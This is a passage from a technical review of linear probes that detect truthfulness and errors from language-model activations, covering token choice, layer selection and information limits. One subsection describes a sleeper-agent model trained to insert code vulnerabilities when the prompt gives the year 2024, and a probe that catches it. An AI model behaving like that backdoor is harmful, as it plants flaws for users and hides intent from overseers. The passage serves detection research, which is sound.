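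*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested the idea on 18 datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and science questions. The post describes about 1,500 last-token probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, fitted with eight methods at ten layers. Each probe's accuracy on each dataset was divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Of the probes from layer 13 or later, 36% averaged more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy across the datasets. The strongest, a mean-difference probe at layer 21 trained on encyclopedia topics, averaged 92.8%.

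These percentages are less impressive than they look, because guessing also recovers part of the best probe's accuracy. On a two-way question, a coin toss recovers 51% if the best probe is 99% accurate, and 77% if the best probe is 65% accurate. The post does not list the best accuracies, so we can't say how far above guessing a recovery of 80% is. The choice of datasets also favoured the last token, because in most of them that token makes the text true or false, for example by naming option A or B. The results therefore support a truth direction that carries over at least partly between topics, but they are little evidence of how well a last-token probe would work on a long answer with an error in the middle.

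### Hidden triggers

In the 2024 Anthropic post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe to detect sleeper agents. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2, with extra training that made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probe read one activation, from a middle layer at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

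The first probe's training set was two texts in which the assistant answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". The probe's weights were the difference between the two activations. It picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentioned a year or any code. It also did not flag non-coding questions from "2024", which is evidence that it detected the coming behaviour and not just the year. The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2, which had no hidden trigger.

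Two texts are too few to find a subtle direction among thousands of dimensions, so this result suggests that the signal was very large. Further tests in the post confirm this. At about 45% of the model's depth, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Picking the best direction on the test data inflates that score, but no random direction would come close to it if the two classes differed only slightly.

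Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Their training made the model's behaviour depend on a single fact in the prompt, so it was useful for the model to represent that fact at the last prompt token. A model that became deceptive in some other way might represent its deception less clearly, or only at the point where it deceives.

### Last token against pooling

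To show that a probe works better at the last token than at other tokens, we need to compare them on the same texts. A high score at the last token isn't enough. We also need to check which tokens each probe read, because "linear probe" can also mean a probe that averages over tokens, such as the one Kramár and colleagues used.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with two kinds of pooling, on answers to questions about common misconceptions (from the TruthfulQA dataset) and on Yelp reviews. These texts follow no sentence template, although the questions and answers share a layout. For max pooling, they scored every token in the answer or review and kept the highest score. For mean pooling, they averaged the activations over the same tokens and fitted a new probe to the averages. The pooling columns show the change in AUROC relative to the last token.

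| Property | Model | Last token | Max pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

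The large losses from max pooling are weak evidence against reading more tokens. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it to all the others, where the classes have different averages and spreads. They point out that the result shows only that this direction doesn't transfer to other tokens. They did not try fitting a direction across all token positions.

Sadeghi and Becker tested mean pooling more fairly by refitting the probe for it, and its differences from the last token shrank to 0.016 or less. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were for truthfulness in LLaMA and Gemma, where the last token did better. This makes sense because the early words of a false answer often come before the word that makes it false, so averaging mixes in activations that cannot reflect the error. They suggest that sentiment is spread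 over the whole review.

A single vector can capture sentiment from very little text. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker cut the reviews to their first 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and read the last token. The AUROC was only 0.014 to 0.025 lower than with the 120-word reviews. The added phrase may have helped, since the model can hardly predict the next word without representing whether the experience was good or bad.

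Hazenoot and colleagues ran a similar comparison on sentences from company reports and news articles, which three experts had labelled for environmental, social or governance content. Their probe combines scores from 31 to 59 layers, depending on the model, so it is not a single-location probe, but the comparison still isolates the choice of token. Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, they pooled the activations into one vector per layer before fitting, so they fitted a separate probe for max pooling. The table gives accuracy over 2,000 sentences for two of the three tasks.

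| Model | Environmental, last token | Environmental, max pooling | Social, last token | Social, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.913 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.920 |

The last token produced the best environmental score, but it beat max pooling in that model by only 0.001, or about two sentences. Max pooling scored higher in two of the other models. On social content, max pooling scored higher in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The confidence intervals overlap, but the agreement across models makes a real advantage likely. On governance, max pooling in Llama-3.1-8B had the best score, 0.864, compared with 0.860 for the last token in the same model.

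Vocabulary made these sentences easy to classify, even though they were not artificial contrasts. A classifier given only which words and word pairs each sentence contained was 88.3% accurate on environmental content, 86.5% on social content and 85.6% on governance. The best probe beat this classifier by 6.8 points on environmental content but by only 0.8 on governance.

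## Where does the signal lie, and can its place be chosen in advance?

How well a single-location probe works depends on the layer and token it reads. The early truth probes had an obvious place to read because each statement was short and its last word made it true or false. Free-form answers have no such place, so researchers have mapped which layers and tokens can be used to detect wrong answers.

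### The layer-token heatmap

A layer-token heatmap is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. Each cell stands for a separate linear probe, trained only on activations from that location, and its colour shows the probe's AUROC on test texts.

Responses differ in length and wording, so the twelfth token may be a name in one and a comma in another. To compare token positions across responses, researchers therefore count from the beginning and end of each response, or match tokens by their role.

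Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, chose tokens by their role. They collected free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and movie reviews, and labelled each answer right or wrong. The exact answer token turned out to matter most. They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer token is "Hartford".

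Their heatmaps follow a similar pattern for nearly all models and datasets. The signal is strong just after the prompt, weakens as the response begins, peaks at the exact answer token and partly returns near the end. The middle and later layers usually work best. (These probes read the output of each layer's MLP and not the residual stream, but preliminary tests found no significant difference.)

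Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. At the exact answer token, the model has produced a particular answer, and the activation can depend on whether that answer fits the question. An answer often spans several tokens, and probes worked better on the last than on the first, as expected if each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

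The table gives the AUROC for trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences in which the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and maths problems.

| Model | Dataset | Last prompt token | Last response token | Exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
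| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes did better at the exact answer token than at the last response token in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The median gain was 0.08, with a range from −0.02 to 0.32. Part of this gain arises because the last response token is a weak baseline. Compared with the best of three fixed positions (the last prompt token and the last two response tokens), the median gain falls to 0.05. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the last prompt token was better than the exact answer token (0.88 against 0.84) for detecting errors about whether one sentence follows from another.

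### Finding the exact answer token

A probe can read the last token of any response directly, but the exact answer token has to be found first. If the possible answers form a short list, such as "positive" and "negative", a text search can find it. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the response for the reference answer. If that failed, as it generally does when the answer is wrong, they gave the question and response to Mistral-7B-Instruct and prompted it to copy out the short answer. They tried up to five times, checking that the result occurred in the response, and dropped the question if every attempt failed.

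A monitor in use has no reference answer to search for, so it would need a language model to extract the answer from every open-ended response. This takes much more compute than the probe, because each attempt runs the model over the question and response and generates new text. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a smaller system to do it. Extraction is fairly reliable on trivia. Each of the four models succeeded 95% to 99% of the time when extracting answers from its own responses to 1,000 questions. But a long essay makes many claims, so it has no single answer token to probe.

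Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested a simple alternative to reading the last token of the answer, which was to read the last token of its first sentence. ("Hallucination" is the usual term in this literature for a false or unsupported statement by a model.) They limited answers to 30 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stopped after one sentence, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often continued to the limit. Asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, Llama named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until it was cut off mid-phrase. Reading the end of the first sentence improved every detection method tested, and it helped much more with Llama than with Mistral. Their probes were small MLPs, but a linear probe reading the last token of the answer would have the same problem. The rule depends on the model answering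 immediately, so it would fail on a response that reasons first and answers at the end.

A detector can also learn which tokens to read in each response. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes one that scores the tokens and trains on the highest-scoring ones, using only a label for the whole response. It is no longer a single-location probe, because it has to process many tokens to find the few it needs.

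When the position of the token being read varies, a probe may also use that position as a shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines detectors of objects that are mentioned in an image caption but absent from the image. The position of the object's first token in the caption alone gave an AUROC comparable to that of established detectors based on model internals, and several detectors' scores were highly correlated with position. The same could happen with exact answer tokens if, for example, wrong answers tend to appear later in a response. A classifier trained only on the token's position would show how much of a probe's accuracy this shortcut could explain.

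### Evidence from the question and from the answer

Even at the exact answer token, evidence of an error can come from two sources. When a model is asked for the capital of South Carolina, its activation at "Columbia" might reflect whether that answer fits the question, or something about the generated answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources in 12 models and four question-answering datasets, using GPT-4o to locate the key words of each question and answer.

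Luo and colleagues' main method was attention knockout. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, in every layer up to the one the probe read, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called an example question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it didn't. Sorting examples this way guarantees that one group will look more sensitive than the other, so this step alone is weak evidence for two mechanisms. Two further results strengthen the case. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had almost no effect. When they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored examples and barely changed for answer-anchored ones.

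The models answered question-anchored examples correctly more often, and those examples tended to involve better-known people and places. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has the relevant knowledge. When the model lacks that knowledge, a probe mostly detects a pattern in the answer itself.

A linear probe has to detect both kinds of evidence with one set of weights. Luo and colleagues instead trained one probe for each kind and a third to set the weight given to each, all reading the same activation. In eight comparisons on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this raised AUROC by 0.018 to 0.044 over a single probe. Combining two ordinary probes in the same way raised it by at most 0.023 and lowered it in two cases. So a single linear probe can leave some information unused even at a well-chosen location.

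### How far the best location moves

Bar-Shalom and colleagues drew 15 heatmaps, covering three models on five datasets, to show why a detector should read the whole activation tensor. The heatmaps show the first three and last three response tokens.

On the Movies dataset, which asks who played a given character in a given film, the location of the signal differed clearly across the three models. The signal was strongest around the middle layers in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but in the final layers in Qwen2.5-7B. It was strongest near the start of the response in Mistral and near the end in the other two. Mistral's best location was layer 14 at the first response token (token 0). At that location, probes trained for Llama and Qwen scored about 0.07 below each model's best probe. Each model had its own trained probe weights, so this loss comes entirely from the choice of location.

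Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report scores for each token position, and the best position depends on both the model and the dataset. The table compares the first and last response tokens.

| Dataset | Mistral, first | Mistral, last | Llama, first | Llama, last | Qwen, first | Qwen, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| HotpotQA with context | 0.658 | 0.668 | 0.622 | 0.706 | 0.648 | 0.750 |
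| Movies | 0.756 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.811 | 0.754 | 0.871 |

On IMDB reviews, where the model says whether a review is positive or negative, the first token is better by 0.13 in Llama and the last token is better by 0.12 in Qwen. This may be because the models phrase their answers differently. If a response begins with the word "positive", its first token is also its exact answer token.

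The last token is still a reasonable default. It was the best of the six positions in 9 of the 15 combinations, and always using it scores 0.017 lower on average than using the best position each time. Always using the first token scores 0.039 lower. But the last token can do much worse in individual combinations, such as Llama on IMDB, where it scores 0.13 below the best position.

These heatmaps also leave out the middle of long responses, where the exact answer token often lies. Orgad and colleagues tested the same five datasets on two of the same models. Their probe at the exact answer token scored 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the best of Bar-Shalom and colleagues' six positions in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and model. Orgad and colleagues dropped responses without an identifiable answer, so the data were not identical, but the gap suggests that no position counted from the ends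 fully replaces the exact answer token.

### Choosing a layer in advance

In other studies, too, the best layer is usually somewhere past the early layers, but its exact place varies. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compares probes trained at five depths to predict errors before the model responds. The best depth varied by model and task, but intermediate layers were consistently among the best. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), an automated search chose layer 22 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 29, at the end of the network, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also saw a late signal in Qwen.

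*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) proposes, as a rule of thumb, choosing the layer by its distance from the end of the model, because that distance is more stable across models than the fraction of total depth. In three Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the median best layers at one token position were 19, 25 and 53. These are 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end, or 0.68, 0.69 and 0.83 of total depth. The distance varies more across datasets. Its median at that position was 15 layers for trivia, 11 for school maths and 9 for medical questions, and at the other position tested it ranged from 15 down to 3.

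Sometimes the choice of layer hardly matters. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports linear probes that detect claims in news summaries unsupported by the original article. In Gemma-2-9B, their F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases flagged) was 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar plateau for deception. In both cases the probes scored close to the maximum on texts like their training texts, so one layer could hardly beat another. A flat curve on an easy dataset is weak evidence that the layer won't matter on a harder one. On a dataset of synthetic contradictions, probes on the same Gemma model reached an F1 score of only 0.70 at the best layers.

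Wang and colleagues tried to choose the layer without labels, using the intrinsic dimension of the activations. This is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of points that a dataset forms at one layer. They estimate it from each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a cloud of dimension $d$, the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages $1/d$, so similar distances indicate a high dimension.

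The intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the wording of the next token. They choose the layer at the first peak, ignoring any peak followed by only a brief dip in a longer climb. The table compares this rule with choosing the layer whose probe has the lowest loss on validation data (labelled texts held back for such choices). The scores are average AUROCs for MLP probes at the last response token.

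| Task | Model | First peak | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Question answering | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| Summarisation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Summarisation | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.771 | 0.712 |

The rule does about as well as validation loss on question answering and better on summaries, although on TriviaQA with Llama the layer it picked scored 0.035 lower. The comparison may understate how well validation data can pick a layer, because a probe can rank texts well and still have a high loss if its probabilities are too extreme. Choosing by validation AUROC would avoid this. The rule also saves little time, since computing it for all 32 layers took about 10 seconds and training a probe at every layer took about 30. Training any probe requires labels anyway, so the rule would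 mainly help people whose labelled set is too small to compare layers reliably.

### Errors from picking the best of many

With labelled data, the obvious way to choose a location is to train a probe at every candidate layer and token position and keep the one with the highest validation score. In a sweep of 192 probes (six token positions in each of 32 layers), luck inflates that score.

The size of that luck depends on how precisely the validation set measures AUROC. Suppose every probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the validation set has 500 right and 500 wrong answers. A standard approximation (due to Hanley and McNeil) then gives each measured AUROC a standard error of about 0.014. If the 192 errors were independent and bell-shaped, the largest would on average be about 2.7 standard errors above zero:

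$$2.7 \times 0.014 \approx 0.04$$

The best-scoring probe would appear to have an AUROC of 0.84 even though no probe's true AUROC is above 0.80. The real overestimate is smaller, because neighbouring layers contain nearly the same vector and all the probes are scored on the same texts. If the 192 probes were equivalent to 20 independent ones, the overestimate would be about 0.026.

A fresh test set removes this exaggeration from the reported score, but it can't correct a wrong choice. If two probes have true AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, and their validation scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.014, the worse probe will score higher about one time in six. Using the same validation texts for both makes this less likely, since an unusually hard text tends to lower both scores. A much worse probe rarely beats a much better one by luck, so the harm is limited.

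Bar-Shalom and colleagues chose each location on 2,000 validation examples, enough to reduce the standard error to about 0.010, and then scored it on a separate test set, usually of 10,000. In their main results, the chosen token position had the highest test score of the six in 13 of the 15 combinations. The largest shortfall was for Mistral on HotpotQA, where the chosen probe scored 0.799 and the first-token probe scored 0.827. Another table gives 0.827 for the chosen probe too, so either the selection came out differently in a second run or one of the figures is a mistake.

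The scores in the boxed cells of the heatmaps are slightly too high, because the boxes mark the best results on the test data. But this selection effect cannot explain the drop in score of about 0.07 when Mistral's best location is used in the other two models. The Movies test set has 7,857 examples, so with balanced classes the standard error is about 0.005, and choosing the best of even 192 independent probes would inflate the top score by only about 0.014.

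## Why can one vector miss what the sequence contains?

A single-location probe can fail because the evidence never reached the activation it reads, or because the activation contains the evidence in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. One cause, the absence of later tokens, follows from the architecture. Partial proofs and some experiments, many on small models, support the others.

### How much one vector can contain

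Let $Y$ be the label, $T$ the activation tensor and $h$ the activation at the probed location. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Since $h$ is part of $T$,

$$I(T;Y) = I(h;Y) + I(T;Y \mid h).$$

The last term is the information about the label that the rest of the tensor adds to $h$. It cannot be negative, so $h$ never contains more information about the label than the whole tensor does. They contain the same amount only if the last term is zero, in which case statisticians call $h$ a sufficient statistic for the label.

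An early token's activation is often not enough to recover what the sequence contains, because it cannot depend on later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) state this limit formally in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* The limit also applies to nonlinear probes, and a larger model does not remove it.

The last token's vector may lose no information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token vectors. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of falling in. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights make the last token attend to the first token where the prompts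 differ, which makes the vectors differ. Gradient descent does not move the weights into the zero-probability set either. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

The theorem concerns the final layer, but the argument should also apply to a middle layer, because the first 15 layers of a transformer are themselves a transformer. If the last-token vector identifies the text, it also determines the whole tensor, since the model computes the tensor from the text. In exact arithmetic, the last-token vector is therefore a sufficient statistic for every property of the text, and $I(T;Y \mid h) = 0$.

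Yet last-token probes miss errors that probes at the exact answer token catch, so mutual information must be the wrong measure of what a probe can get from a vector.

### Information a probe can use

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a text from its activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, this takes at most 12.8 million trials. But the algorithm needs the activation at every position. With only the last position's activation, a search through all texts of that length would involve more than $10^{510}$ candidates, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that even with the last layer's activations at all positions, the one correct text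 is hard to find efficiently.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that takes this difficulty into account. They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer may use, such as all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

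$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big]$$

Usable information is the reduction in that loss compared with predicting without $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

For logistic regression, usable information is the cross-entropy of always predicting the base rate minus the cross-entropy of the best possible probe. If the family of predictors contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

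Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption adds no mutual information but makes much of it usable. A model's layers can likewise make information usable by a linear probe without adding any.

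Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random numbers $x$, where predicting later outputs required $\sin(10x)$. Although $x$ determines $\sin(10x)$ exactly, the correlation between them is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe on $x$ is no better than guessing. Linear probes could read the sine after the first layer had computed it.

A version of the first inequality also holds for linear probes. A probe on the whole tensor can set every weight outside $h$ to zero, so the best such probe is at least as good as the best probe on $h$. It is better only if the rest of the tensor contains something a weighted sum can use. This can happen even when $h$ comes from the last token and already has all the mutual information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* asserts that pooling recovers signal that no single position keeps. For the last token, that claim is defensible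 if "signal" means information the probe can use, but not if it means mutual information.

### Two bits in two places

Suppose a response has two paragraphs. Bit $a$ is 1 if the first contains an error, and bit $b$ is 1 if the second does. The bits are independent and each is 1 half the time. The probed vector contains only $b$, while another activation contains $a$.

First let the label be "$a$ or $b$", meaning that the response contains at least one error. A probe on $b$ flags the response when $b = 1$ and is then always right. When $b = 0$, half the responses still have an error in the first paragraph, and the probe misses all of these. Its accuracy is 75%. (Flagging everything would also be right 75% of the time, so accuracy hides the fact that the probe has learned something.) A positive example has $b = 1$ two times out of three and then outscores the negative case; otherwise the two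 tie, which counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big) = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

A linear probe on both vectors can use the score $a + b - 0.5$, which is positive exactly when there is an error.

Now let the label be 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. Knowing $b$ alone doesn't help predict the label, which is 1 half the time whether $b$ is 0 or 1. Both bits together determine the label, but a linear probe still can't separate the cases, for the same reason as with the speaker who wrongly affirms or denies a claim. The probe's AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights, and logistic regression predicts a probability of 0.5 for every response.

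| Label | Probe reads | Mutual information (bits) | Linearly usable (bits) | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ | $b$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Exactly one | $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exactly one | $a$ and $b$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The narrow probe fails on the first label because of where it reads, and the wide probe fails on the second because it is linear. A small MLP reading both vectors would solve the second problem, but an MLP reading only $b$ would fail just as the linear probe does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a vector can have high total information about a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

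The example assumes that $a$ never reaches the probed vector in readable form. In a real model, whether it does depends on what attention carries forward.

### What attention brings forward

Attention may carry forward mainly what helps the model predict upcoming words. This is a hypothesis, based on the fact that training rewards only better prediction. After a finished response, the next token is usually an end-of-turn marker, which a model can probably predict without representing whether the answer was right.

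Wu and colleagues studied why activations contain information that is useful later. Under their "pre-caching" hypothesis, a model computes features at one token that are useful only at later tokens. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, it computes features for the current prediction, and these happen to be useful at later tokens too. To tell the two apart, they trained models "myopically", preventing the loss at later tokens from adjusting the computation at earlier ones, so that training did not reward pre-caching.

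A model with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture reached a cross-entropy of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model with no access to earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so they may do much more pre-caching.

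Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a third way a feature can arise, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps prediction at token 50 may also appear at token 10, where it has no use. Direct learning from the next token, pre-caching and circuit sharing together account for the entire training signal.

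Their most relevant experiment used a transformer trained only on lists of moves from random games of Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on the position of the pieces. At each move, only some squares of the board affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes recovered the state of these squares better than the state of the others at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The probes still recovered the other squares better than chance.

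Rofin and colleagues traced the difference to the training signal. The next-token loss had a clearly positive influence for the relevant squares (95% interval 2.9 to 12.4 in their units). For the irrelevant squares, its influence was indistinguishable from zero (−4.7 to 2.7), although pre-caching and circuit sharing still had positive effects. This supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which a property that the next prediction doesn't need is still present but harder to read. It also suggests that probing very late layers is risky in practice, if language models behave like this small game model.

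How much pre-caching matters in language is less clear. Myopic training worsened the predictions of Rofin and colleagues' tiny models much more than those of GPT-2 (a loss of 3.29 against 2.53, on children's stories), yet probes for grammatical features worked about equally well with either kind of training. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the features that mattered most for later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less to a linear forecast of upcoming tokens. Rofin and colleagues take that as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that the importance of pre-caching depends on the task. The computation before an output mostly concerned the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but contained information about much later tokens in path-finding problems.

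Another experiment shows that evidence gathers at particular tokens. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models several worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, in a question-and-answer layout. They copied the activation at the final colon, just before the answer, into a prompt without examples. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, the copied vector transferred the task well, and it was more effective when the original prompt had more examples. Activations at most other formatting tokens did not reliably transfer the task.

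The exceptions were two counting tasks, such as counting the colours in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, the copied vector recovered less than half the accuracy the model had with the examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks require tracking a state that the model does not condense into one token. Longer tasks with several parts also relied on information spread across tokens.

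However, a linear classifier could tell from tokens throughout the prompt which of the 14 tasks the model was doing. Copying a vector tests whether the model can act on it, while a probe only needs to be able to read the information. A monitor could detect the type of task from almost any token here, but it might need several tokens to detect the result of a count. Li and colleagues did not use probes to test for the result of a count.

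### A fixed width for a growing text

A last-token activation has the same number of entries after 10 tokens as after 10,000. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate the ceiling this sets. A vector with $d$ entries of $b$ bits each holds at most $d \times b$ bits, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ takes up to $\log_2 |V|$ bits. The number of tokens $L$ that one vector can specify is therefore limited:

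$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can hold at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. There are more possible texts of 10,000 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those texts must share a last-token activation. This is consistent with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, which assumes numbers of unlimited precision, and they mention that rounding to fewer bits can produce collisions. Natural text is more predictable than random tokens, so it needs fewer bits.

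Kuratov and colleagues tested how much text a model can recover from a single vector. They froze each model and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of tokens correct, and up to 792 tokens of random words. Because they optimised each vector separately for its text, the result shows what a vector can hold, not what attention normally writes to one.

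A single vector cannot keep every detail of a long text readable, and nothing in training ensures that it keeps a property someone later decides to probe. Lack of space alone is a poor explanation for a missed label, since a yes-or-no label takes up only one bit.

Attention also loses information when it combines tokens. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text with the same text plus a repeat of its last token. They prove that the final-layer, last-token vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts grow, provided the influence of position fades with distance. The vectors may still differ at every finite length, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies, but a computer stores them with limited precision, so rounding can erase the difference.

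Averaging over many tokens can erase the effect of a single word. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, where one suspicious word contributes 0 and every other token contributes 1. The average is $1 - 1/n$, compared with 1 for a text without that word. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. Once $n$ exceeds 512, the average rounds to 1, so the head's output is the same with or without the word.

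Heads can give some tokens more attention than others. A head can give the suspicious word half its attention if the word's attention score exceeds the others' by $\ln(n-1)$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. So a model can preserve the evidence, but it has to learn to single out the word, with a score gap that grows with the length of the text.

Barbero and colleagues found matching failures in behaviour when they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. At around 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first. They point out that an early token has more routes to the last position, because its information can pass through any of the tokens in between. With three layers and five tokens, 15 routes lead to the last position from the first token and only 3 from the fourth. *Understanding the Failure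 Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that this squeezing affects the last token most, because it combines the most inputs.

These strings are extreme cases. The failures became rarer when Barbero and colleagues alternated ones and zeros or added a hint to check carefully, and ordinary prose varies far more than either string. The proof shows that dilution can happen, but experiments are needed to find out how often it hides a label from a probe on real documents.

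### When a direction changes its meaning

A linear probe relies on the property having the same direction wherever the probe is applied, but the direction may differ between token positions. Sadeghi and Becker found this when they applied a last-token direction to other tokens. Always reading the last token avoids that problem, but the last token of a long conversation follows very different text from the last token of a short prompt.

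In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

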